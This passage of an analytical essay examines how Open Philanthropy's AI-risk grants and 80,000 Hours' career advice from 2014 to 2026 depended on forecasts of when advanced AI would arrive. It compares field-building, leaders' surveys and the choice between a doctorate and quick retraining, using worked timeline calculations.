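Karnofsky's estimate also left up to a 90 percent chance that AI would take longer than 20 years, in which case field-building has a clear advantage. He preferred work that would be useful in many scenarios to work that depended on a precise forecast. He had reason to start at once because AI might arrive early, and the likelihood that it would arrive later made it sensible to start work that would be slow to produce results.

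For the first year he committed mainly staff time. Senior staff time was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy, and he knew of few projects that were ready to fund. He assigned Dewey, formerly of FHI, to the cause full time, and he and Nick Beckstead, another senior member of staff, planned to spend much of their own time on it. They would talk to leading researchers, work out which technical problems mattered most and study how earlier philanthropists had helped technical fields grow.

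### The grants from 2016 to 2019

Open Philanthropy committed about $11 million to AI risk in 2016 (Karnofsky, *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*) and about $40 million in 2017 (Karnofsky, *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*). The table lists some of the grants.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, over five years |
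| 2016 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million | Technical safety research |
| 2016 | FHI | about $2 million | Support for an existing organisation |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | General support and a partnership, over three years |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million | General support, over three years |
| 2017 | Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford | about $2.75 million together | Technical safety research |
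| May 2018 | Seven doctoral students | about $1.2 million | Fellowships, over five years |
| June 2018 | MIRI | $150,000 | Stipends for people changing career |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | General support, over two years |
| May 2019 | Eight doctoral students | about $2.3 million | Fellowships, over five years |

The Berkeley grant funded the kind of field-building Karnofsky had described. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, would lead the centre. Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, let those already interested spend more time on it, and give the subject a secure place within AI research. Its staff had been studying how philanthropists build fields and had found that successful efforts very often included new academic centres.

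The doctoral fellowships had a similar purpose. More than 180 people applied for the first seven, and the fellows had a broad mandate to decide which research would be most valuable (Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*). Open Philanthropy also planned to bring them together once or twice a year to build a community. The 2019 class had eight students and nearly doubled the spending (Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*). A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2018 would finish in 2023, with 13 years of Karnofsky's 20-year period left.

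MIRI's career-change stipends were a faster way to bring people into the field. They were meant for programmers and other technically skilled people who wanted to leave their jobs to work on AI safety (Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*; Good Ventures is the foundation that paid for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended). Such people need much less training than new students, so this kind of field-building is more useful if AI comes early. The grant for the stipends was one of the smallest on the list.

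#### OpenAI

OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It received about three fifths of the money Open Philanthropy committed to AI risk in 2016 and 2017. Under the agreement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

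The chance that AI would arrive early was central to the argument for this grant. Open Philanthropy's staff thought AI risk would be disproportionately important if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that a laboratory at the frontier would then probably have far more influence on events than a group that worked only on safety. They also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship with OpenAI to help them respond to whatever happened. The chance of early arrival therefore led Open Philanthropy to seek influence over a developer, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's advice it led to direct research.

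The reasoning treats the arrival date of advanced AI as fixed. If the $30 million grant helped OpenAI build powerful systems sooner, it would have left less time for the centres and students that Open Philanthropy was also funding. OpenAI had other funders, which limits how much the grant could have sped it up, but critics later accused the company of hastening the arrival of advanced AI.

Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it explained the grant. Amodei was also one of the advisers whose judgments led to the 10 percent estimate.

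#### MIRI

MIRI received less in 2016 than it could have used, partly because of beliefs about when AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to review some of MIRI's recent mathematical work, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research agenda. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the work they reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions.

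Open Philanthropy decided not to give MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead because its own assessment might be wrong, and because MIRI had brought people into the field, approached the problem differently from everyone else, and described the danger in depth long before most others. The grant supported MIRI's research without strongly endorsing it.

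A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, after an outstanding machine-learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. It was still sceptical on balance, but now saw a better case that the research might be extremely valuable. It had also made more AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI was less likely to look like an outsized endorsement. Neither reason answers the advisers' point about early arrival. When Open Philanthropy made another grant to MIRI in 2019, it saw the pros and cons much as before.

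### Reservations and reviews

Karnofsky expected people to disagree with his decision, and he listed his own doubts in the second post. He worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community had formed an echo chamber, and that companies and academics might do all the necessary safety work without his help. He also thought that preventing catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy, or that planning for such a distant and poorly understood danger might be futile. He feared that publicity about AI risk could do harm by leading to exaggerated news stories, badly timed regulation and hostility from the researchers he needed to win over. He still thought a funder in his position should be willing to take this kind of risk.

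To test his views, he and his colleagues asked to talk to 35 AI researchers they didn't already know well, and had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, which weakens the conversations as evidence of how strong the opposition was.

At the end of the first year, Karnofsky called AI risk "a very long-time-horizon cause" and said he couldn't point to any tangible impact yet. A year later, he saw hints of impact in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where Open Philanthropy's work was more mature and aimed at nearer-term results. His staff had finished an internal review of the AI grants, and he said they might summarise it publicly later. In a 2017 talk, Dewey said AI risk was still taking up a lot of senior staff time.

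A funder should expect this from slow field-building, but an unsuccessful programme would look the same after two years. Open Philanthropy tried to make the Berkeley grant easier to judge by recording a forecast with it. Its staff gave a 50 percent chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The grant covered only about $1.1 million a year, so the centre would have needed other funders to reach $2 million.

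In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the centre for another five years, giving nearly $12 million to expand its research and train more students (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*). The renewal was twice the size of the original grant, which shows that the funder was satisfied with its investment. It is harder to tell whether the centre made AI safer, and a forecast about budgets and reputation could not have settled that.

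## 80,000 Hours' advice on AI careers, 2014 to 2019

A reader of 80,000 Hours had one career to plan and could waste years of it on a bad guess about when AI would arrive, whereas Open Philanthropy could spread its grants over many people and many possible arrival dates. Staff at 80,000 Hours wrote career reviews, which describe a type of job and who suits it, and problem profiles, which explain a cause and how to work on it.

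At first this advice changed few careers. The staff recorded a "significant plan change" whenever someone reported switching plans because of 80,000 Hours and expecting to do more good as a result. They recorded 75 in 2014, 245 in 2015 and 1,465 in 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017).

80,000 Hours released a problem profile on AI in April 2016, a month before Karnofsky announced his priorities. Its *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) reported that many experts saw a significant chance of machines surpassing human abilities "sometime during this century". This gave readers a reason to care about AI, but the 84-year range was too wide for a student to know whether to plan for 2030 or 2090. The piece relied more on neglectedness, since total funding was well under $10 million a year. The main opportunity it described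 was research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics, the kind of work that Ord had wanted to leave mostly until later.

### Robert Wiblin's 2017 problem profile

A year later, Robert Wiblin, who hosts the charity's podcast, scored the problem in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017). He gave it 15 out of 16 for scale, because the staff estimated a 1 to 10 percent risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence in the next 100 years. He gave it 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, because it received about $10 million of funding a year, and 4 out of 8 for solvability, because the staff thought doubling the effort would remove about 1 percent of the risk. Together, these estimates imply that another $10 million a year would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

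None of the scores depends on when AI arrives, so a catastrophe in 2030 counts the same as one in 2110. The neglectedness score uses current funding, so it would have been 8 out of 12 whether the field was about to stall or to grow a hundredfold. Cotton-Barratt's formula instead uses all the work people will have done by the time they need a solution.

Elsewhere in the profile, Wiblin cited the FHI survey of the most-cited AI researchers as evidence that powerful AI could arrive within his readers' lifetimes. He returned to the surveys to answer the objection that it might be too early to work on the problem. He granted that if human-level AI was hundreds of years away, its builders might use completely different methods, which would make research done in 2017 obsolete.

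He gave three replies. First, the surveys suggested perhaps a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 20 years, so people should start in case it did. Second, even if AI was at least 50 years away, nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, and solving it might take a series of insights that had to come one after another. Third, people who acted now could set up the infrastructure for later action, even if their research did not help directly.

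Only the reply about the surveys depends on AI arriving early, and a 10 percent chance of that is a weak reason to choose a career unless early work has unusually high leverage. Cotton-Barratt's direct-value and growth models give different results for early work. If human-level AI is certain to come within 70 years and has a 10 percent chance of coming in the first 20, the odds of early against late arrival are 1 to 9. With his colleagues' other median estimates, a unit of work on the early problem is then worth 1.7 times as much as one on the late problem in the direct-value model, but a third as much in the growth model. So this reply works if the main benefit of research is the research itself, but is weak if the main benefit is attracting more people.

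The reply about a series of insights is Ord's serial depth argument, the one he had trusted least among his reasons for starting early. It still applies if AI arrives late, but it is weaker. Suppose the chain of insights will take between 1 and 100 years, however many people work on it, and is as likely to take 5 to 10 years as 10 to 20, or 20 to 40. If AI is 50 years away, a field that starts now has an 85 percent chance of finishing in time, and waiting ten years lowers that to 80 percent. If AI is 20 years away, waiting ten years lowers the chance from 65 to 50 percent, about three times as large a drop.

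Building infrastructure, like all slow field-building, is most useful if AI arrives late. Wiblin similarly wrote earlier in the profile that if useful research were impossible in 2017, people could still build a community to do it once progress was easier.

A reader who was sure that AI was 50 years away could therefore accept two of Wiblin's three replies. But each reply suggests a different job. Someone who fears early arrival should work on systems like those that already exist, someone worried about a long chain of insights should look for basic results that apply to many kinds of AI, and someone who wants to build infrastructure might recruit, raise money or run an organisation. Wiblin didn't connect the replies to the career options he listed. He put technical research first, because there was a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, followed by strategy and policy research,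 and then indirect work such as publicising the cause. He let readers choose among these by personal fit, but didn't explain how their choice should depend on when they expected AI to arrive.

### Miles Brundage's guide to AI policy careers

The charity's other large piece on AI in 2017 was a guide that included no arrival date. Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy at FHI, wrote it with help from the charity's staff. The first episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin's *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017), came out that June, shortly after the guide.

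In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage argued that policy questions needed urgent answers for three reasons: solutions can take a long time to put into practice; some questions are easier to settle early, before the technology has matured and people's opinions and interests have become locked in; and nobody can say when particular capabilities will arrive or rule out surprisingly sudden advances.

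The point about locked-in interests is the most useful of these for someone who expects human-level AI to arrive late. Companies and armies can become attached to AI decades before it matches human abilities, so the best time to agree on rules may pass long before the danger arrives. On that view, a policy researcher should focus more on how much money and power governments and companies already have at stake in AI than on when human-level AI will arrive.

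Brundage distinguished short-term policy issues, such as driverless cars and biased algorithms, from long-term ones, such as the safety of much more advanced AI. He estimated that less than 10 percent of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems, which made long-term policy the more neglected area. He warned that the distinction wasn't firm, since the long-term issues might arise sooner than many people expected. Because experts disagreed so much, he told readers to focus on "understanding the range of plausible scenarios" instead of any specific forecast.

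His career advice still suited a long wait better than a short one. He thought it would probably be years before putting long-term policies into practice became as important as research on them. Because nobody could yet tell which government office or company would matter most, he advised readers to build career capital (skills, credentials and contacts), rise as high as they could and be ready to move. He suggested that those without clear credentials in the subject spend the next few years gaining knowledge and experience. A 22-year-old who followed this advice in 2017 would be 32 if AI arrived in ten years, and probably too junior to make important decisions.

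Some of the people involved in the guide seem to have wanted a firmer treatment of dates. In the reading list, Brundage recommended a 2016 White House report on AI but told readers to examine critically its claim that policymakers should do the same thing today whatever their time horizon. In an appendix, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy listed the strategy questions he most wanted answered, including which milestones best tracked progress towards transformative AI and how likely each was to be reached in the next 5, 10 and 15 years.

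The guide now carries a notice that it is probably outdated and refers American readers to a later article. 80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* argues that a significant number of people should build expertise in American policy on the long-term effects of AI. It draws partly on conversations with three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, and three congressional staffers. Building this expertise is also slow. Neglectedness was a large part of the argument, as it had been in 2016. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a description of this kind of career on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls policy work as important as technical work but more neglected. At the time, perhaps 20 to 50 researchers worked full-time on technical safety.

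### The priority paths

By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours staff had listed "priority paths", careers they were especially excited about and that people usually didn't consider. Technical AI safety research was one, and it became their largest focus that year because they thought it was "the most urgent area where we could make a contribution". In the annual review's summary and its account of this work, they didn't tie this urgency to a date.

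80,000 Hours' new approach was to write about a career path, invite readers to apply for coaching, and help the most promising applicants individually. In September 2017 the website had about 163,000 visitors. About 3,000 of them spent at least five minutes on a career review or problem profile, 225 people applied for coaching, and the staff coached 41. The staff expected eight of those 41 to make a large change to their career plans within 18 months, such as starting work in one of the priority paths. They recorded 50 changes of that size in 2017, up from 19 in 2016.

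By then, more than 15 people were in graduate school and aiming to do technical safety research because of 80,000 Hours. Over half of those who had switched to technical safety were in their early or mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, knew something about effective altruism, and had found the charity's writing on AI safety more concrete about what to do next than anything else they had read.

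The advice was slow to produce results. On average, readers who made a large change of plan did so about two years after first finding the website. 80,000 Hours estimated that 40 percent of the people who made such changes in 2017 were already having an impact, compared with 72 percent the year before. The staff said this was because more of the 2017 group were going into research and still had to train for it.

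As 80,000 Hours moved towards the area it thought most urgent, the results of its work moved further into the future. The two shifts are compatible if AI is 20 years away. Someone who first read the website in 2017, changed plans in 2019 and trained for five years would start work in 2024. If AI arrived 10 to 20 years after 2017, the window Wiblin gave, they could work for 3 to 13 years before it arrived. If it arrived seven years after 2017, they would only just have finished training.

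The staff also reported, among their mistakes and problems for the year, that readers had misunderstood 80,000 Hours' views on career capital and were choosing options the staff didn't always agree with. A reader could reasonably have misunderstood, since Brundage's guide recommended building career capital to anyone who couldn't enter a top policy job directly.

80,000 Hours' view of AI wasn't independent of the other groups' views. Wiblin had interviewed Bostrom, Brundage, Dewey and the head of MIRI for the profile. In December 2017, 80,000 Hours was trying to raise $1.02 million and expected Open Philanthropy to provide between a third and a half of it. Much of the agreement about AI in 2017 among Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Oxford researchers came from the same few conversations.

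### The surveys of organisation leaders

80,000 Hours surveyed people who ran or worked at effective altruist organisations to find out which skills were scarce. In August 2017, 38 people answered its questions for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). In June 2018, 37 people answered similar questions for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The 2018 respondents included four people from Open Philanthropy, two from FHI and one each from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Most of the 37 were at charities and research groups that didn't specialise in AI.

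Both surveys asked respondents which kinds of people their own organisations needed more of, and which the whole community needed more of. In 2018 the question covered the next five years, and each person could pick up to six answers. The table shows how many respondents picked each skill.

| Skill | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole community, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole community, 2018 |
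|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and technical AI expertise | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Movement building, public speaking and campaigning | 8 | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| Government and policy expertise | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |

In 2017 the leaders thought the community needed machine-learning experts and movement builders equally. A year later more than twice as many chose machine learning. Neither survey asked when they expected AI to arrive, though expecting it sooner might well have led them to vote this way. The changes were also only five or six votes each, and the 2018 sample added people from OpenAI and the Berkeley centre, who might be expected to want machine-learning experts.

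The leaders were still interested in growth. In both years they thought the main bottleneck was turning people who were already involved into full-time workers, and then making those workers more effective. They thought reaching new people mattered less. Developing people who are already involved is a faster way to build the field, so it still helps if AI comes early.

Demand for some skills also changed faster than people could train. In 2016 the organisations badly wanted web developers and engineers, but in 2017 nobody picked web development as something the whole community needed. A student who spends five years learning a scarce skill is therefore betting on which skills the field will lack in five years, as well as on when AI will arrive.

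### What the leaders would trade for people and money now

Both surveys asked how much less a donation was worth if it came later, which gives a yearly discount rate. In 2017 the median of 17 answers was 14 percent, so a typical leader valued $100 now as much as $114 a year later. The answers ranged from 3 to 44 percent, with the highest from young projects that might run out of money. In 2018 the median was 16 percent, which makes $100,000 now worth about $156,000 in three years. The average nearly doubled, from 15 to 28 percent, because six people gave rates above 50 percent.

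In 2018 the staff also asked respondents to think of their last good hire and say how many years later two equally able people could arrive and together be worth the same as that one person arriving when they did. The median of 24 answers was two years. If two hires in two years are worth one now, each year of delay divides a hire's value by the square root of 2, or 1.41, which is a discount rate of 41 percent a year. Three respondents said six months, which implies a rate of 300 percent.

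The chance that AI would arrive first can't explain a rate this high. Suppose a hire is worthless once AI arrives, and that the chance of its arriving is the same every year. If AI hasn't arrived in two years, a person who starts then can expect as many useful working years as one who starts now. The table shows what two later hires would be worth under several beliefs from the period about when AI would arrive, counting from 2017, if its arrival were the only reason to prefer a hire now.

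| Belief about arrival | Yearly chance | Chance of arrival within two years | Value of two hires in two years, compared with one now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: 10% within 20 years | 0.5% | 1% | 1.98 |
| The 2017 profile at its earliest: 10% within 10 years | 1% | 2% | 1.96 |
| Ord's 2017 median of 2034 | 4% | 8% | 1.84 |
| The earliest median in FHI's 2017 exercise, 2024 | 9% | 18% | 1.64 |
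| What the leaders' median answer would require | 29% | 50% | 1.00 |

A leader in 2018 could have justified the median answer by timelines alone only if they thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2020. Even the FHI researcher with the earliest date should have preferred the two later hires by a wide margin.

Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model also gives little support for hiring one person in 2018 over two in 2020. In that model, a year of work adds the same amount to the final total whenever someone does it. If AI arrives in 2038, the one person hired in 2018 contributes 20 years of work and the two hired in 2020 contribute 36. The single early hire contributes more only if AI arrives before 2022.

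His growth model fits the leaders' answers much better, because one extra person increases a bigger field by a smaller percentage. Adding one person to a field of 100 increases it by 1 percent. If the field grows by 41 percent a year, it has 200 people after two years, and the same percentage increase takes two people. The leaders' median answer matches the model's result for a field that doubles every two years.

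Growth that fast was plausible in 2018. Many of the organisations had been expanding their budgets by more than 50 percent a year, and 22 donors whom the staff had surveyed separately expected to increase their giving by 28 percent a year for five years. By later counts, the AI safety field grew about 35 percent a year between 2017 and 2025. At that rate, two hires in two years are worth 1.1 times one hire now, so if the leaders had growth in mind, they were close to right about its speed.

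The staff were surprised by the figures and suggested five explanations:

- A project might fail if it couldn't hire someone at once.
- Respondents might see their problem as extremely urgent.
- Staff hired today might manage or recruit others, which is the feedback in the growth model.
- The community might face rapidly diminishing returns on certain kinds of talent.
- Respondents might have assumed that both later hires must work at their own organisation.

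Of these, only urgency could come from beliefs about AI, and it would have to be far greater than anyone expressed in the period. A few respondents said they saw little value in the second person because their organisation didn't need two people with the same skills. The question wasn't meant to measure that, and it would inflate the implied rate.

80,000 Hours warned readers several times about these results. Many respondents had answered hard questions quickly, from instinct. About a third of those invited hadn't replied, and each question got only 25 answers on average. Some respondents had probably seen the previous year's results, which could have influenced them. An organisation about to run out of money might have a very high discount rate that made no sense for the community as a whole. 80,000 Hours had "very low confidence" in the figures for donations, and strongly cautioned against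 making substantial career changes because of the figures for hires.

The warning mattered because the 41 percent rate would have undermined much of the charity's own advice. At that rate, five years of training is worthwhile only if it makes someone 5.7 times as useful. At the 16 percent rate for donations, the person needs to become about twice as useful, and at the 1 percent a year implied by the most urgent reading of the profile, a 5 percent gain is enough. The staff had helped more than 15 people into graduate school by the end of 2017, which makes sense at the lower rates but is hard to defend at the highest.

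In April 2019 the 80,000 Hours staff added a note to both surveys, explaining that the phrase "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that it was more useful to name the specific skills whose shortage limited progress on a particular problem. A month later they wrote that the dollar values leaders had put on recent hires weren't a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers.

### The advice in 2025 and 2026

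80,000 Hours' later advice gives much more weight to when AI might arrive. In 2025 the charity decided to focus on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, partly because its staff thought AGI could arrive by 2030. Some effective altruists objected that an organisation meant to advise on many causes was concentrating too heavily on one.

In a May 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi (2026), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios for when AI would outperform people at most tasks, ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He said forecasters he trusted gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would begin to automate AI research in 2026. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 at 60 percent.

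In 2017 the charity had used a 10 percent chance over 10 to 20 years, and now Todd was using 10 percent for a single year. The two aren't quite comparable, because AI that automates its own development could still be worse than people at many jobs. Clark's figure works out at about 29 percent a year, which is the yearly chance the 2018 leaders would have needed to justify their answer about hires. For anyone who shares Clark's view and thinks that safety work loses its value once AI research is automated, timelines in 2026 would explain a discount rate that they couldn't explain in 2018.

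Both conditions are doubtful. Todd's evidence came largely from people at AI companies and from forecasters in the San Francisco Bay Area, and both groups probably expect faster progress than most people do. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 did not expect artificial general intelligence until 2050. Safety work would also probably continue after AI research was automated, and might matter more then.

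In 2017 the typical recruit to technical safety went to graduate school, but 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* now directs readers to a guide on getting into AI safety in three months. Todd recommended doing a short course of reading, choosing between technical, policy, communications and organisational work, asking people at the target organisations what they needed, applying widely, and finishing one project to show employers.

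The change partly reflects a bigger field with more kinds of job. Operations was among the most wanted skills in 2018 and was still scarce in 2026, according to Todd. Only three people in 2018 thought the community needed more communications skills, but by 2026 he called communications another huge bottleneck. An experienced manager or journalist can fill these jobs without years of retraining.

Todd thought the right timing depended on career stage, so he didn't tell everyone to plan for the shortest scenario. A new graduate and a senior government official, for example, have very different leverage. Cotton-Barratt had drawn the same distinction in his 2017 talk, but it played little part in the charity's problem profile that year.

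Suppose a graduate in 2026 can either start useful work in three months or train for five years, which would make each later year of work three times as valuable. If AI arrives in 3 years, she contributes 2.75 years of work by starting quickly and none by training. If it arrives in 10 years, she contributes 9.75 years by starting quickly and the equivalent of 15 by training. If it arrives in 30 years, the figures are 29.75 and 75. Assume also that fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives sooner, so a year of work counts ten times as much in the 3-year scenario, and three times as much in the 10-year scenario, as in the 30-year one. If she considers the 10-year and 30-year scenarios equally likely, she should start quickly only if she gives the 3-year scenario more than about a 53 percent chance.

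An official who already has influence gains much less from five years of preparation. If preparing would make each of his later years only 20 percent more valuable, acting now is clearly better if AI arrives in 3 or 10 years. If AI takes 30 years, preparing is slightly better, at 30 years' worth of work against 29.75, but that gain is tiny compared with what he would lose if AI came sooner.

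## A doctorate or an engineering job: training advice from 2017 to 2019

In July 2017 Amodei said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the natural way into AI safety research was a doctorate in machine learning. In November 2018 the charity behind the podcast published a guide that offered software engineers a way in after a few months of study. Both routes led to technical safety research, one of the charity's priority paths, but the doctorate took about five years longer. The people who gave this advice hardly used beliefs about when AI would arrive, though such beliefs should matter when choosing between the two.

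### The advice to get a doctorate

When Wiblin interviewed Amodei for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Amodei and Christiano were the only members of OpenAI's safety team, and a third person was about to join. Amodei said that plenty of AI researchers cared about safety, but too few people were very good at machine learning. OpenAI wouldn't lower its standards for applicants who wanted to work on safety, so he advised students to get a doctorate in machine learning with the best supervisor they could find.

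He also described ways around it. Some people did a year or two of a doctorate, took an internship at OpenAI or DeepMind, and got a job. Google ran a one-year residency for people who wanted to learn machine learning from its researchers. Olah, who worked at Google, had never been to college, though Amodei thought people without degrees had to show even more ability than those with them. Amodei had trained as a physicist and did no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. He wouldn't have told anyone with a doctorate to do another. He suggested that anyone unsure should build the model described in a recent paper and see whether they were quick at it and enjoyed it.

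Others in the field supported getting a doctorate, by advice or example. Christiano finished one in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, recommended a machine-learning doctorate in March 2018 because that was where the field most lacked people (80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*).

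Amodei gave no probabilities for when AI would arrive. He was sure that artificial general intelligence would come eventually, and planned to work on safety until it did, "whenever that is". He thought it would be better for it to arrive in a politically stable world, and that a long wait could be bad if the instability of the past year was the start of a trend. He also said some of the hardest safety problems might be impossible to solve until the last couple of years before it arrived, in which case a later arrival would only postpone the rush. Wiblin compared this to a student who always writes the essay the night before, whatever the deadline. If Amodei was right, the field will most need skilled people in those last years, which is a reason to choose long training, provided it ends before then.

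Christiano did give probabilities, the 15 percent within 10 years and 35 percent within 20 that someone quoted to Hanson. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his 2018 interview, he also expected AI to change the world gradually. He didn't connect either view to how long a student should train.

### Catherine Olsson's guide to the short route

Catherine Olsson was a research software engineer at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Her 2018 guide for 80,000 Hours, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, was aimed at people who already had a technical degree or similar experience and could pass a software engineering interview at Google. They usually also had to be willing to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

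Some of them had no need to retrain. OpenAI's safety team, MIRI and Ought, a research organisation, were all advertising for engineers without machine-learning experience. For the other jobs, Olsson recommended these steps:

1. Read engineers' accounts of debugging machine-learning programs, to find out whether the daily work appeals.
2. Learn the basics from an online course in a few hours a week, or ask an employer for time to do so.
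3. Send a study plan to the team you hope to join and ask for comments.
4. Read a few dozen papers in one subfield and rebuild a few of its main algorithms, which takes at least 200 hours.
5. Apply to the safety teams at DeepMind or OpenAI, to related groups at Google, or to the centre at Berkeley. If that fails, try a one-year residency or a job that gives relevant experience.

Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work, or about a year at four hours a week. Olsson told readers not to invent new algorithms or study safety at this stage, because well-known algorithms were better practice.

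Her example was Daniel Ziegler, who had joined OpenAI's safety team that May. He and Olsson described their careers to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming*. Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT and was admitted to Stanford's machine-learning doctorate with hardly any background in the subject. He went on leave after two weeks. A few months later he asked Amodei how to prepare for a job at OpenAI, and Amodei sent him a colleague's list of about fifty important papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

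Ziegler and a housemate spent six weeks on the list, sometimes working 12 hours a day. They read 20 to 30 of the papers and rebuilt a handful of the algorithms, spending two to ten days on each. They lost a week to one bug caused by a fault in the software library they were using. Ziegler then received offers from OpenAI and MIRI, and became the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. Wiblin pointed out that the doctorate might have taken four to seven years.

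Ziegler and Olsson both said their success was only weak evidence that others could do the same. Ziegler admitted his knowledge was still shaky after the six weeks and that he had got through parts of the interviews without understanding some of the basics. He expected most people to take somewhat longer. Olsson said OpenAI wouldn't have been hiring quickly if she had left her doctorate in a different year. She still thought most software developers could make the change if they had the time. A few had tried working with OpenAI's safety team and given up because they found machine learning too painful.

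Even so, in 2019 Ryan Carey, a researcher at FHI who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, said that many software engineers were asking him how to quit their jobs and move into AI safety (Bye (2019), in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*).

### Why they left their doctorates

Neither Olsson nor Ziegler left because they expected AI to arrive soon. Ziegler needed to catch up on machine learning and had no research idea of his own that he thought would make much difference. A medical scare that turned out to be a false alarm also made him reconsider. Olsson had spent three years on a doctorate in computational neuroscience and found the work solitary and slow.

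Ziegler said that systems better than people at many intellectual tasks might come in "not all that much time", and that he preferred to study methods likely to be in use over the next couple of decades. These views helped him choose OpenAI's research over MIRI's. But the reason he gave for not staying at Stanford was the quality of the work he expected to do there.

Olsson thought people could move between the two routes. She thought a doctorate was best for someone who had a definite project or needed years with an excellent mentor. She also thought a year or so as an engineer could be a good way to choose a project. Ziegler felt much better prepared for a doctorate after a few months at OpenAI than when he had started one.

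The two routes also teach different things. Olsson divided the work into four kinds: ordinary software engineering, turning ideas into working models, choosing research directions, and theory. The researcher Adam Gleave wrote in a later guide, *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, that good software engineers could usually learn to build models, but that learning to choose research directions and do theory took a long time and required working with experienced researchers, on a doctorate or in an industrial laboratory.

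Engineers can make researchers more productive too. Ziegler estimated that about 75 percent of a machine-learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. He built prototypes at OpenAI, which gave Christiano and another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, more time to think about the methods. He believed that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least six months.

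### What the arrival date costs a doctoral student

A software engineer in 2018 could start safety work almost immediately or do a five-year doctorate first. If the chance of AI arriving is the same every year, Karnofsky's estimate of a 10 percent chance within 20 years means a 2.6 percent chance that it arrives before she graduates (1 − 0.9^(5/20)). A 50 percent chance within 10 years means a 29 percent chance (1 − 0.5^(5/10)). Christiano's figures give 8 to 10 percent. If the yearly chance instead starts near zero and rises steadily, the 2.6 percent becomes 0.7 percent and the 29 percent becomes 16 percent.

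The doctorate would also take up an eighth of a 40-year career even if AI never arrived. If her doctoral years are worth nothing in themselves, each later year has to be worth 1.14 times as much as a year of engineering for her to break even. A 10 percent chance of AI within 20 years raises that figure only to 1.16, assuming safety work has no value after AI arrives. Nobody can predict the benefit of a doctorate that precisely, so Karnofsky's estimate gave students almost no reason to avoid one.

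If AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 10 years, a doctorate has to make a student at least 1.45 times as useful to be the better choice. That threshold would lead a student who expects a 30 percent gain to take an engineering job instead, but it would not change the choice of one who expects a doctorate to double her value.

The field would also be larger when she graduated, about 4.5 times as large if it grew by 35 percent a year, as it did between 2017 and 2025. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, if the total work done so far grows as fast as the headcount, a year of her work after the doctorate would be worth less than a quarter as much as a year before it.

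The table shows how many years of engineering each year after graduation has to be worth for the doctorate to be the better choice. In the last two columns, each year of the doctorate counts as half a year of engineering.

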